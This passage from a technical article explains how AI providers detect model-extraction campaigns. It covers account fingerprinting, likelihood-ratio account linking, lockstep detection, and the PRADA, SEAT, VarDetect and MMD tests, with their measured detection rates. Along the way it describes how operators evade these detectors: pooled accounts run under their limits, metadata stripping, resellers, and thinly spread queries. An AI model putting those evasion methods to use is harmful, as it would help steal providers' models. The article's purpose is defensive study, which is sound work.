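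*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that one family of attacks evades Blacklight's similarity matching on images, and proposes checking the classifier's answers as well as the queries. During an attack, the probabilities the classifier returns are correlated from one query to the next, while those for unrelated images should be independent. This is unlikely to help against someone copying a model with a series of unrelated tasks, because the answers would be unrelated too.

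### Timing, topics and follow-up questions

A session has features that a single query lacks, such as the regularity of its timing. A provider can measure this by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between requests by the average gap. The result is close to 0 for a program that sends a request every 100 seconds and about 1 for requests that arrive at random. It is usually above 1 for a person who asks several questions in a few minutes and then leaves for the day.

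Regular timing shows that a program is sending the queries, which is normal for an API. Timing is more useful for comparing accounts, because two unrelated programs are unlikely to pause and resume at the same moments for weeks.

A provider can measure the breadth of an account's queries by assigning each query to a topic and computing the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of queries on topic *i*. The value e^H is the effective number of topics. It is 4 for an account that divides its queries equally among four topics, and about 1.2 if 97% of the queries are on one topic and 1% are on each of the other three. A campaign that targets one skill and a tax adviser's chatbot will both have low values. A relay that forwards many people's requests through one account may have an unusually high value.

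People often ask a model to correct or explain its answer. A program that collects training data usually has no reason to, so a high share of single-exchange sessions is another clue to extraction. However, automatic translation and product labelling also produce such sessions. Some extraction traffic also includes follow-up questions, because campaigns that collect long programming sessions need them and relayed traffic contains any that the real users asked.

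Together, these measurements form a behavioural fingerprint of an account. Anthropic has built behavioural fingerprinting systems and separate tools for finding coordinated accounts, but it hasn't published which features they use or how often they are wrong.

### Account data and the agencies' warning signs

Account records contain more direct evidence of a common operator. A provider can compare payment cards, billing addresses, email domains and registration times, as well as the IP addresses and hosting companies that requests come from. An API request may also show the name and version of the software that sent it and the order of its HTTP headers.

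The first three rows of the table list the usage measures that the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended. The other rows come from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which summarises campaign behaviour the agencies described elsewhere in their advisory. The ways of measuring each sign and the innocent explanations are illustrative examples.

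| Warning sign | How a provider could measure it | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Usage out of proportion to the subscription | Value of a month's usage at API prices, divided by the subscription fee | A programmer runs coding agents all day |
| Maximum use by a new account | Time from registration until the account first reaches its limit | A company moves a finished product from another provider |
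| Enterprise-scale throughput | Text processed per minute, compared with accounts of the same type | A small company's app becomes popular |
| Similar registration and payment details | Number of matching fields between accounts | An employer buys accounts for its staff |
| Frequent switching between models | Number of changes of model per day | A developer is comparing models |
| Thousands to millions of queries on one topic | Largest topic's share of the account's queries, and its total | A retailer labels its product reviews |

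The subscription ratio works only for customers who pay a flat fee, because the bills of customers who pay per request rise with their usage. If a $200 subscription supports usage that would cost $6,000 through the API, the ratio is 30, and several people may be sharing the account, or a program may be using it.

A well-managed pool of accounts can avoid the more obvious signs of extraction. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes central systems that spread requests over pools of premium accounts according to availability and quotas. StepFun, one of the accused companies, reportedly balanced sessions across a pool of employees' accounts. No account in such a pool needs to exceed its limit, but dozens of accounts all running close to their limits would be unusual, which the provider can see by comparing them.

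### How weak clues add up

Most clues are too weak to link two accounts on their own. A provider can combine them by asking how much more often each clue occurs when two accounts have the same operator than when they don't. The logarithm of this ratio is the log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = ln [P(clue | same operator) / P(clue | different operators)]

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the provider can add up the scores of independent clues. These figures are invented to show the calculation:

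| Clue that two accounts share | Same operator | Different operators | Ratio | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered within the same hour | 40% | 2% | 20 | 3.0 |
| Same hosting company | 30% | 1% | 30 | 3.4 |
| Same software version | 60% | 10% | 6 | 1.8 |
| Same active hours | 50% | 10% | 5 | 1.6 |
| All four | | | 18,000 | 9.8 |

Whether a score of 9.8 is enough depends on how rare linked accounts are. Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts and one operator controls 1,000 of them. The chance that two randomly chosen accounts both belong to that operator is about 1 in 10,000. A score of 9.8 multiplies those odds by 18,000, which gives 1.8 to 1, or a probability of 64%. That justifies an investigation, but closing accounts on this basis would harm many honest customers.

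A clue that doesn't match counts against a link. In this example, different software versions would contribute ln(40%/90%), or −0.8. Missing information should contribute nothing, since it may be missing for many reasons.

Adding the scores is correct only if the clues are independent within each group of pairs. A provider that counts related clues separately will be too confident. For example, accounts at one hosting company may all use the software that the company installs, in which case the matching version adds no information. Leaving out the version match lowers the combined ratio from 18,000 to 3,000 and the probability from 64% to 23%.

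A provider can estimate the percentages for unrelated accounts from random pairs of customers, but it has to estimate those for linked accounts from campaigns it has already caught. If the operators of those campaigns reused payment cards across accounts, the provider will give shared cards too much weight and overlook operators who use a different card for every account.

### From pairs to clusters

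100,000 accounts form about 5 billion pairs. A program can avoid scoring them all by comparing only accounts that share at least one rare feature, much as locality-sensitive hashing compares only texts that match in at least one band. It then links each pair that scores above a threshold and looks for groups of linked accounts.

Suppose the threshold is 9.2, the score at which a link becomes more likely than not in the example above. Five accounts have these scores:

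| Pair | Score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 13 |
| B and C | 11 |
| A and C | 8 |
| D and E | 14 |
| C and D | 10 |
| Every other pair | −1 |

The simplest method puts accounts in the same cluster if a chain of lines connects them. It joins A to C through B, although the direct evidence linking A and C is too weak on its own. But it also joins all five accounts because of the single line between C and D, which might come from a shared VPN server. In a large population, a few such coincidences can connect thousands of unrelated customers.

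A stricter method merges two groups only if the average score between them is above the threshold. It joins A and B first, then adds C, because C's scores with A and B are 11 and 8, which average 9.5. Of the six pairs between this group and the group of D and E, one scores 10 and five score −1, so the average is about 0.8 and the groups stay separate. This method may split a real campaign if its operator keeps several pools of accounts apart.

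Once a provider has identified some of a campaign's accounts, the content of their queries can help it find the rest. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, simulated campaigns in real chat traffic and assumed that the provider already knew 30% of the accounts. Searching for other accounts whose topics shifted in the same direction recovered 96% to 100% of all the campaign's accounts. These figures are optimistic, because Khilar chose the thresholds using the test data and assumed that the provider knew the size of the campaign.

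### Lockstep detection

Researchers who study fraud on social networks look for lockstep behaviour, in which a group of accounts repeatedly does the same things at about the same time. Sellers of fake "likes" need many accounts to like the same pages, so hiding the connections between accounts isn't enough to avoid detection.

CopyCatch, which Alex Beutel and colleagues developed for Facebook in 2013, searches for at least *n* users who liked the same *m* pages, with the likes for each page falling within a short period. Many people like the same page at about the same time when it appears in the news, but the same users coincide on several pages much less often. If a user had a 1% chance of liking each page in the relevant hour, and the choices were independent, the chance of matching a group on five pages would be one in 10 billion.

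SynchroTrap, a 2014 system by Qiang Cao and colleagues, compares accounts in pairs. It treats two actions as the same if they involve the same object, such as a page or an IP address, at nearly the same time. It then computes the Jaccard similarity of the two accounts' actions and clusters the accounts that are similar enough.

Fraudar, which Bryan Hooi and colleagues published in 2016, looks for a group of accounts and objects with unusually many connections between them. It starts with all the accounts and objects and repeatedly removes the one that contributes least to the total connection weight. Of the groups this produces, it keeps the one with the highest total connection weight per member. Fraudsters often disguise their accounts by also connecting them to popular objects, so Fraudar gives each connection a weight of 1/ln(*d* + *c*), where *d* is the number of accounts connected to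 the object and *c* is a small constant. With *c* = 5, a connection to an object with 10 accounts counts about four times as much as one to an object with 100,000.

In API traffic, the objects could be prompt templates, payment cards, hosting companies or newly released models. A provider might look for accounts that started using the same template in the same hour, switched to a new model together and stopped on the same day. Operators can avoid this detection by using their accounts at different times, but they then collect answers more slowly or need more accounts.

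These methods need distinctive objects or precise timing. Khilar tested Fraudar in a monitor that could use only the content of queries. Fraudar caught simulated campaigns in at most 1% of the weeks that contained one. It raised false alarms in 2.9% of the weeks without a campaign, above Khilar's target of 1%. The test left out payment and timing data, so we can infer little from it about how Fraudar would perform with them.

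### When links mislead

Everyone in an office, a university or a student residence may use the same public IP address. Khilar, who used a public chat log that identifies users only by scrambled IP addresses, warns that treating each address as an account counts everyone who shares it as one user. An address should therefore count for less when many established customers use it. Coworkers may also use the same company card and software and work the same hours, so an honest company can produce almost every clue in the earlier example. A provider may have to ask the company who its users are.

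Popular templates cause a similar problem with text. If a widely read website recommends a prompt, thousands of strangers will copy it. A provider can give each template a weight of ln(*A*/*a*), where *A* is the number of accounts on the service and *a* is the number that use the template. With 100,000 accounts, a template that only five of them use has a weight of 9.9, while one that 20,000 use has a weight of 1.6. The provider must keep these weights current, because a new public template looks rare on its first day. Teams that test a model with a standard set of questions from several accounts are harder to tell apart from a campaign, because both may send the same queries.

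Unrelated companies that buy through the same reseller look linked because their accounts share its payment and network data, so a ban on that reseller's accounts can affect all of them. Investigators can also miss real links if one campaign buys from five resellers, because its accounts then have five sets of payment and network data, and only their queries or timing connect them.

Some intermediaries, including certain aggregators, remove identifying metadata, so all their customers look alike to the provider. SecureWorld also lists automated metadata removal among the methods that the agencies attributed to the campaigns. Missing metadata can show that a request came through an intermediary, but it is poor evidence of extraction because honest developers also use these services for convenience or lower prices. The provider can require the intermediary to pass on a stable code for each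 user, which would restore part of the account-level history without revealing names.

### Sharing indicators between providers

When providers each see only part of a campaign, they can recover some of the missing information by exchanging indicators such as IP addresses, email domains, template fingerprints and codes derived from payment cards. In February, Anthropic was sharing technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud companies and authorities.

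A report from another provider can turn a weak suspicion into a strong one. The pair of accounts in the earlier example had a 23% chance of having the same operator. If a second provider has independently linked the same two email addresses, and such a report is 50 times as likely when accounts share an operator as when they don't, the probability rises to 94%. The report adds less if both providers relied on the same IP address, because that would count the same evidence twice.

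Providers can compare some indicators by exchanging hashes instead of the underlying data. They must normalise the data in the same way and use the same hash function, and for embeddings they also need the same embedding model. Plain hashes give little protection to short values. There are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, for example, so anyone can hash them all and find the match. Adding a secret value before hashing prevents outsiders from doing this, but the participating providers have to share that secret. In Blacklight, by contrast, a single provider keeps the salt to itself and replaces it regularly.

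Indicators also go out of date. The FBI's warning *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (December 2026) advises organisations to check IP addresses before blocking them, because cloud companies may reassign an attacker's address to a harmless customer. The same applies to extraction campaigns that use cloud servers or residential connections. Shared indicators should therefore include the dates they were observed and be given less weight as they age.

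There is no settled way for competing companies to organise this exchange. SecureWorld points out that the agencies called for sharing between providers, cloud platforms and aggregators without saying who would run it or what legal protection participants would have. According to ASIS's *Distillation AI Systems*, the White House also plans to give US AI companies information about foreign distillation attempts. That would help a provider recognise operators the government already knows about, but the provider would still need its own logs to find the accounts they control.

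## Can statistics on a batch of queries tell extraction from ordinary use?

A statistical test measures a property of a whole batch of queries, such as how far apart they are, and compares the result with that for ordinary customers' queries. Unlike fingerprinting, it doesn't require queries or accounts to have something specific in common. A large enough difference gives the provider a reason to investigate, even if every query in the batch looks harmless.

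The first of these tests were developed for image classifiers and applied to one account at a time. They caught the attacks they were designed for but work poorly on text. A test for language models published in 2026 does much better, but it needs large batches and has been tried only on queries from existing datasets.

### PRADA: distances between images

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) presents a detector for attackers who have only a few genuine images. Such an attacker sends those images first and trains a rough copy of the classifier on the answers, then uses the copy to choose small changes to the images and sends the changed versions. The size of the change is usually fixed, so many of the new images lie at about the same distance from an earlier one. Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an honest customer's images to follow a roughly normal distribution,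 as distances between random points in a bounded space do.

PRADA keeps separate records for each account and handles each new image in four steps:

1. The classifier assigns the image to a class, such as the digit 7.
2. PRADA measures the distance from the image to the nearest stored image that the account sent earlier in the same class. It adds this distance to a list.
3. It stores the new image only if the distance is above a cutoff, which depends on the distances of the images already stored. This leaves out near-copies and keeps the number of comparisons down.
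4. Once the list holds more than 100 distances, PRADA removes those more than three standard deviations from the mean and checks whether the rest look normal.

For the last step, PRADA uses the Shapiro–Wilk test. It sorts the *n* distances from the smallest, x₍₁₎, to the largest, x₍ₙ₎, and computes

W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the mean and the aᵢ are constants based on how *n* normally distributed numbers would typically be spaced. W is close to 1 if the distances look normal and lower if they don't. PRADA raises an alarm when W is below a threshold δ.

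PRADA needs more than ten distances, but ten are enough to show the calculation. Suppose an honest customer's images have distances of 3.1, 3.9, 4.4, 4.7, 4.9, 5.1, 5.3, 5.6, 6.1 and 6.9. These are spread around 5 much like a bell curve, and W is 0.996. An attacker sends three genuine images with distances of 4.4, 5.1 and 5.9, then seven altered images that are each 1.0 from their originals. Seven of the attacker's ten distances are identical, and W is 0.65. With a threshold of 0.95, only the attacker would trigger an alarm.

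Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on a classifier for handwritten digits and another for German traffic signs. On the digits, with δ = 0.95, PRADA detected all three attacks they tried and raised no false alarms. Two of the attacks switched from genuine to altered images after 100 queries, and PRADA detected them after 120 and 140. The third began with thousands of random images, and PRADA detected it after 5,560 queries.

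PRADA did worse on traffic signs. At δ = 0.87, it missed one of four attacks because that attack's larger changes to the images happened to produce distances like those between genuine signs. At δ = 0.94, it caught this attack after 440 queries but raised many false alarms in a simulation of a self-driving car that photographs each sign repeatedly as it approaches. The other simulated customers sent images drawn at random from a dataset, so PRADA had the most trouble with the only honest queries that were related to one another, as real customers' queries often are.

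PRADA also depends on the attacker altering images. *D-ADD* (2025) points out that PRADA's assumption suits attacks that mix genuine images with synthetic ones from a different distribution. The Knockoff Nets attack instead sends ordinary photographs and has no fixed step size to detect.

*FDINet* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested PRADA on four image classifiers in batches of 500 queries. PRADA detected 97% to 100% of the batches from attacks that altered genuine images. It detected at most 39% of attack batches made up of other natural images, and on the classifier where it reached 39% it also flagged 36% of benign batches. It detected 1% to 34% of batches of images generated by a neural network. PRADA flagged nothing in batches of 50, but this is little evidence against the method, which makes no decision until it has more than 100 distances. *ES Attack* (2020) reports another test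 in which PRADA flagged none of 300,000 synthetic images, probably because they lay too close together.

### SEAT and VarDetect

*SEAT* (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) looks for pairs of similar images within an account. It uses the same kind of neural network as Chen, Carlini and Wagner, which gives an image and its altered copies similar embeddings, but also trains it on copies altered specifically to confuse it. The provider can count the pairs whose embeddings are very close and flag an account with too many as suspicious. Zhao and colleagues describe the underlying idea as a difference in "similarity structure" between extraction queries and benign ones.

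The number of pairs makes this a sensitive measure. An account with 1,000 images has 499,500 pairs. If two unrelated images look similar once in a million times, an honest account of that size will have about 0.5 similar pairs on average. An attacker who sends 100 images and nine altered versions of each also sends 1,000 images, but each group of ten contains 45 similar pairs, for a total of 4,500.

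Liu and colleagues report that in its original test, SEAT flagged fewer than 0.05% of benign accounts across 13 sets of image queries, and attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. Yao and colleagues also tested SEAT, using the target classifier itself as the encoder. With 500 queries, it detected 69% to 91% of batches containing altered images and 75% to 90% of those with synthetic ones. For natural images, the rate ranged from 0% to 65%. This makes sense because SEAT looks for similar pairs, and a collection of different photographs contains few of them.

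Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, used VarDetect to check whether an account's images resembled those the classifier was built to recognise. VarDetect uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a short code (32 numbers here) and learns to rebuild the image from it. They trained the network on the classifier's own training images and on versions of them mixed with random noise, pushing the codes of the clean images towards 0 in every position and those of the noisy images towards 5. They expected the codes of an attacker's images to be closer to those of the noisy images, even though the network's training included no attacks.

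VarDetect keeps the last 100 queries from each account and compares their codes with those of the training images. It measures the difference between the two sets using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Liu and colleagues later used for text.

Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect on classifiers for clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. Their attackers sent random noise, altered versions of genuine images, or unrelated photographs. One group of honest customers sent normal test images, and another sent related images from classes the classifier had not learned. At a threshold of 0.5, VarDetect flagged every type of attacker on all three classifiers and neither group of customers on any. The threshold had to be fairly precise, because at 1.0 VarDetect missed the attackers using unrelated photographs on two classifiers, and at 0.25 it flagged the customers sending images from unlearned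 classes on two.

Pal and colleagues tested blocking accounts that crossed the threshold. When an attacker copied a traffic-sign classifier using unrelated photographs, blocking cut the copy's accuracy from 94% to 7%. It did much less against an attacker who altered genuine clothing images. That attacker's copy reached 75.5% accuracy, compared with 84.7% without VarDetect. The first images in this attack were genuine, so the attacker probably collected many useful answers before crossing the threshold.

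Yao and colleagues' own detector, FDINet, also measures how far queries are from the classifier's training data. It compares the target network's internal response to each image with its responses to 20 to 100 typical training images from the same class. With only 50 queries, it detected at least 80% of the batches from each of six attacks on all four classifiers. Like VarDetect, it works better when the classifier's task is narrow. A customer of a traffic-sign classifier has little reason to send pictures of furniture, so images unlike the training data are suspicious.

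### Why the image detectors fail on text

Liu and colleagues applied PRADA and SEAT to text embeddings, keeping the detectors' original scores and decision rules where possible. PRADA flagged 51.6% of benign query streams and 49.0% of attackers' streams. SEAT flagged 14.3% of benign streams and 15.0% of attackers' streams. An alarm from either detector is therefore almost useless, because an honest customer is about as likely to cause one as an attacker (the likelihood ratio is 0.95 for PRADA and 1.05 for SEAT). They did not test VarDetect.

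PRADA fails partly because someone copying a language model has no reason to change each query by a fixed amount. The distances between questions drawn from Wikipedia have no sharp peak, and the distances between ordinary customers' queries don't reliably follow a normal distribution either. A customer may ask several versions of one question and then change the subject, which produces some very short distances and some long ones. PRADA also looks for the nearest earlier query in the same class, and a chatbot has no fixed classes.

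Honest customers send many similar queries when they fill in a template, while a copier who wants broad coverage avoids repetition. Similar queries can therefore be a sign of ordinary use rather than extraction, the opposite of what SEAT assumes. Liu and colleagues found signs of this when they adapted SEAT to large batches of text. The average detection rate was 33.9% when they raised an alarm only for too many similar pairs. It rose to 78.2% when they also raised one for too few, but false alarms rose from 7% to 13%.

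A detector like VarDetect would face a different problem with a general-purpose language model. The model's training data covers almost every subject, so a question about contract law or a request to fix a program would not be out of place, whether it came from an attacker or an ordinary user.

General methods for finding unusual text did not reliably tell individual extraction queries from benign ones. Liu and colleagues tested two, measuring how often an extraction query received a higher score than a benign one, where 50% is chance. DATE, which trains a language model to recognise normal text, reached 49.5%. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a query lies from the centre of benign traffic relative to that traffic's spread, reached 70.1%, compared with at least 97.6% on the tasks for which other researchers had proposed it. Liu and colleagues therefore compared whole batches of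 queries.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Liu and colleagues estimate how likely it is that a batch of incoming queries came from the same source as past benign traffic. They use a small, publicly available model to convert every query into an embedding, and scale the embeddings to the same length. They then compare the embeddings in the incoming batch with those in a batch of benign queries.

The comparison uses a kernel, a function that turns the distance between two embeddings into a similarity score:

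k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The score is 1 for identical embeddings and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. Liu and colleagues set a base value from the typical distance between benign embeddings, then average the scores for bandwidths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times that value. This lets the test respond to both small and large differences.

For a benign batch of *m* embeddings x and an incoming window of *n* embeddings y, the estimated squared MMD is

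MMD² = [1/(m(m−1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

This is the average similarity within the benign batch, plus the average similarity within the window of incoming queries, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. Suppose these three averages are 0.60, 0.80 and 0.50. The squared MMD is then 0.60 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.40. If both groups came from the same source, all three averages would be about 0.60 and the result would be close to 0. Random variation can make it slightly negative.

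MMD can find differences that comparing average embeddings would miss. For example, if embeddings were points on a line, benign queries might all lie near 0, while half the incoming queries lie near −1 and half near 1. Both groups would average about 0. But the incoming queries would be far from the benign ones, so the similarity between the two groups would be low and the MMD would be high.

The provider needs a threshold that separates real differences from chance. Liu and colleagues set it without using any attack data:

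1. They set aside 80% of the benign queries as a reference pool and keep the other 20% for testing.
2. They draw two batches from the reference pool, compute the squared MMD between them, and repeat this 1,000 times.
3. They take the 95th percentile of these scores as the threshold, so 5% of the benign comparisons exceed it.
4. They compare each incoming window with 20 benign batches of the same size and average the results. If the average is above the threshold, they flag the window.

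This procedure flags far fewer than 5% of benign windows because its threshold is the 95th percentile of single comparisons, while each window's score is an average of 20, which varies less. When Liu and colleagues compared each window with only one benign batch, the false-alarm rate was 5.3%, and it fell to 0.3% with 20 batches. The rate therefore depends on the number of comparisons as well as the percentile, so a provider that changes that number has to measure the rate again.

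### Why small campaigns are hard to detect

MMD has a second definition that shows what happens when campaign queries are mixed with ordinary ones. The kernel implicitly gives each query *x* a position φ(x) in a space with very many dimensions. Pal and colleagues define MMD as the distance between the average positions of two groups in that space. Let μ_b be the average position for benign queries and μ_a the average for campaign queries. If the campaign makes up a share ρ of a window, the window's average position is

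μ_w = (1 − ρ)μ_b + ρμ_a

Subtracting μ_b gives

μ_w − μ_b = ρ(μ_a − μ_b)

and squaring the length of both sides gives

MMD²(window, benign) = ρ² × MMD²(campaign, benign)

At a share of 50%, a quarter of the squared signal remains. At 10%, only a hundredth is left, and at 5% a four-hundredth.

The provider has to distinguish this signal from noise. When two batches of *n* queries come from the same source, the noise in the squared MMD is roughly proportional to 1/*n*. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore depends on *n*ρ² times how different the campaign's queries are from benign ones. If the share ρ halves, each batch must be about four times as large for the same chance of detection.

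Liu and colleagues measured the effect of window size on five of their datasets. Their results follow the order that *n*ρ² predicts:

| Queries in the window (*n*) | Campaign share (ρ) | Campaign queries | *n*ρ² | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 1 | 4.8% |
| 1,500 | 5% | 75 | 3.75 | 74.4% |
| 1,500 | 10% | 150 | 15 | 93.6% |

With windows of 100 queries, the test can barely detect a 5% share, since false-alarm rates in the same experiment reached 1.2%. VarDetect, which also used 100 queries, detected attackers at a 15% share on the clothing classifier but did not detect them at 5%. It could work with such small windows because the attackers' images differed greatly from the training data.

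If a window of 1,500 queries is enough to detect a campaign that makes up 10% of them, a campaign that makes up 1% needs a window of about 150,000. The larger window contains 1,500 campaign queries instead of 150, so a thinly spread campaign can collect more answers before the test has a good chance of detecting it. A very large window would also make harmless changes easier to detect. If 1% of honest customers start using the model for a new task, the squared signal falls by the same factor as it does for a campaign.

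The result also depends on whose queries the provider puts in a window. With *k* campaign queries in a window, *n*ρ² equals *k*²/*n*. If one account sends 1,500 campaign queries, testing them alone gives a value of 1,500. Mixing them with 28,500 queries from other customers reduces it to 75. Testing suspicious accounts separately is therefore more sensitive, but each account needs enough traffic to fill a window. At the rate of Alibaba's accounts on the campaign's peak day, an account would send 1,500 queries in less than two days. Moonshot's relayed traffic averaged six requests a day per account, and at that rate it would take 250 days.

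If a relay's customers ask the same kinds of questions as the provider's own customers, μ_a is almost equal to μ_b, and no practical window size will reveal a difference. The test might still detect the relay if its customers use different languages or have different interests.

### Results on fourteen pairs of datasets

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 pairs of datasets, each with one set of extraction queries and one set of ordinary queries. The extraction queries came from four published methods:

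- One pair set machine-generated medical questions against medical questions from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.
- Another set reading-comprehension questions wrapped in an extraction template against the same kind of questions without it.
- Four pairs set queries selected from Wikipedia text against news articles, film reviews or social media posts.
- The other eight set random words or Wikipedia sentences against the inputs for four standard language tasks.

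They used windows of 1,500 queries and mixed in different shares of extraction queries. For each pair, they tested 50 benign windows, 50 made up entirely of extraction queries, and 50 at each mixed share. They repeated this three times with different random samples. They also adapted several older methods to the same windows and set their thresholds on the same benign text.

| Method | False alarms | 5% share | 10% share | 25% share | 100% share |
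|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 99.3% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

MMD had the fewest false alarms and the highest detection rate at every share except 5%, where Mahalanobis distance detected more. That exception is hard to interpret because Mahalanobis distance flagged benign windows almost 50 times as often. Comparing the methods at the same false-alarm rate would be fairer. Lowering MMD's threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile on five pairs raised its detection rate at a 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6%, but also raised its false-alarm rate from zero to 1.6%.

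Those five pairs were easier than average, which is why their 74.4% is higher than the 59.0% for all 14. Detection at a 5% share also varied with the embedding model, from 52.0% to 72.1% across five models, while false alarms stayed between 0.3% and 1.7%.

The average of 59.0% combines very different results. Liu and colleagues detected the template-wrapped questions in every window, even at a 5% share. The eight pairs based on language tasks show how much the source of the queries matters. These are their detection rates at a 5% share:

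| Ordinary queries | Random words | Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 88.0% | 52.7% |
| Pairs of sentences to compare (MNLI) | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| Reading-comprehension inputs (SQuAD) | 86.0% | 4.0% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 90.7% | 4.0% |

The average detection rate is 82.5% for random words but 18% for Wikipedia sentences. The ordinary queries from SQuAD and BoolQ are also based on Wikipedia articles, so campaign queries taken from Wikipedia closely resemble them. Even when campaign queries had a 10% share, Liu and colleagues detected only 60.7% and 51.3% of the windows in the two pairs that combine Wikipedia sentences with these datasets, compared with at least 99% in each of the other 12 pairs.

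### Why real traffic may be harder

The differences between the pairs suggest that the test partly detects which dataset a text came from. Film reviews and encyclopedia articles differ in subject, length and style, and MMD would detect these differences even if nobody were trying to copy a model. In the campaigns reported in 2026, the attackers asked for programming and data analysis, which many ordinary customers also request. When such queries make up a small share of a batch, they may resemble the Wikipedia sentences hidden among Wikipedia questions more than the random words.

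The false-alarm rate of 0.3% also comes from favourable conditions. Liu and colleagues randomly split each set of ordinary queries into a reference part and a test part, so both parts have the same mix of subjects. A real provider compares today's traffic with an earlier week's, and the mix may have changed since then.

Random sampling also hides the differences between customers. A benign window in the experiment is a cross-section of a dataset, but a window from a real account contains one customer's work. If a law firm uses a general-purpose model only to summarise contracts, its queries will differ greatly from the provider's overall traffic. Because these queries fill the firm's entire window, MMD would probably flag it as readily as a window full of extraction queries. The provider could reduce this problem by comparing the firm with other law firms or with the firm's own past use,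 but it would then need a separate reference for each type of customer and would have little to compare a new account with.

The number of windows makes the false-alarm estimate look more certain than it is. The 0.3% is about six alarms in 2,100 benign windows, but the 50 windows in each run came from the same pool of queries and could overlap. Such windows can behave alike, as the results for Mahalanobis distance show. On the medical pair, its false-alarm rate averaged 33.3% over three runs with a standard deviation of 47.1 percentage points, which is what would result if the method flagged every benign window in one run and none in the other two. In that case, the 150 windows amount to little more than three independent observations.

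Liu and colleagues note that their datasets do not cover all languages, multi-turn conversations, queries that use tools, or traffic from a working API. None of their extraction sets resembles the long programming sessions or relayed conversations that Anthropic described. The benign sets include no queries from a retailer labelling product reviews or a university running a benchmark. The main results also rest on the assumptions that the reference traffic contains no campaign queries and that the attacker doesn't adapt to the test.

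The method used only the text of the queries, but a provider could combine an MMD score with account data and timing. The test is likely to be most useful for a narrow service, such as a medical assistant or a sentiment classifier, where honest customers send similar queries and the provider can collect a stable reference. For a general-purpose model, a high score shows that a batch is unusual, but an investigator still has to find out why.

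## Can queries alone show that separate accounts are working together?

If an operator gives every account its own payment card, network address and registration date, the provider can link the accounts only through their queries. Khilar built a monitor for this case and tested it on real chatbot conversations. It caught simple campaigns in most weeks, although each account looked ordinary. But it also flagged honest groups with a shared task, and it failed when the campaign's accounts were a small part of the population.

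### What a per-account test misses

Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, tested PRADA, the detector based on distances between images, against an attacker using many accounts. They sent 2,500 extraction queries to a classifier for handwritten digits. When one account sent them all, PRADA flagged 46.2%. When 400 accounts took turns, each sent only six or seven queries, and PRADA flagged none because it needed at least 50 from an account to run its test. When the researchers pooled the queries from all the accounts, PRADA flagged 83.1%.

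On a busy service, however, pooling every account's queries would make the campaign harder to detect among the unrelated traffic. A provider would do better to find the accounts that belong together and test their queries separately from everyone else's.

### Comparing accounts in pairs

Yao and colleagues included a test for colluding accounts, which look separate but serve one campaign, in FDINet, their detector for image classifiers. They noticed that images chosen by the same extraction method lie at similar distances from the classifier's training images, so they compare the average distances for two accounts, *u* and *v*:

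t = (x̄ᵤ − x̄ᵥ) / (s√(1/nᵤ + 1/nᵥ))

Here x̄ is an account's average distance, *n* is its number of measurements and *s* is the pooled standard deviation. From *t* they calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both accounts drew on the same source. If the p-value is above 0.05, they conclude that the accounts are colluding.

Treating a high p-value as evidence of collusion reverses the usual logic of a statistical test. A high p-value may only mean that there is too little data to find a difference. Suppose two accounts have average distances of 5.2 and 5.0, with a standard deviation of 2. With 50 measurements from each account, *t* is 0.5, so the rule classifies them as colluding. With 50,000 from each, *t* is about 16 and the rule classifies them as unrelated, although neither average has changed. Yao and colleagues reduced the risk of linking honest accounts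 by first removing those that FDINet classified as benign, and they used 50,000 queries from each account.

They simulated a service with 100 accounts, 2 to 20 of them colluding, and reported an accuracy above 91% for all six extraction methods. But a test that never found collusion would be correct for about 96% of all pairs, because the 100 accounts form 4,950 pairs and even 20 colluding accounts form only 190 of them. Their formula could also mean that they counted only colluding pairs, in which case the figure would not reflect honest accounts that the test wrongly linked.

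The test also had trouble distinguishing two extraction methods, Knockoff Nets and ActiveThief, when both took their images from the same collection. Two unrelated attackers using the same public dataset could therefore look like a single operator.

Comparing two accounts also provides little evidence when an operator uses many. Suppose a campaign's queries are 11 times as concentrated on a topic as independent queries would be, an excess of 10. If the operator distributes them at random among 50 accounts, Khilar's calculation gives each pair of accounts a similarity of only 10/50 = 0.2. But each account's similarities to the other 49 add up to 9.8, and a monitor that examines all the accounts together can use this total.

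### How the monitor finds a group

Once a week, Khilar's monitor searches for a group of accounts whose combined queries are more unusual than those of the groups it found in past weeks. It first converts each query into an embedding and summarises each account's topics.

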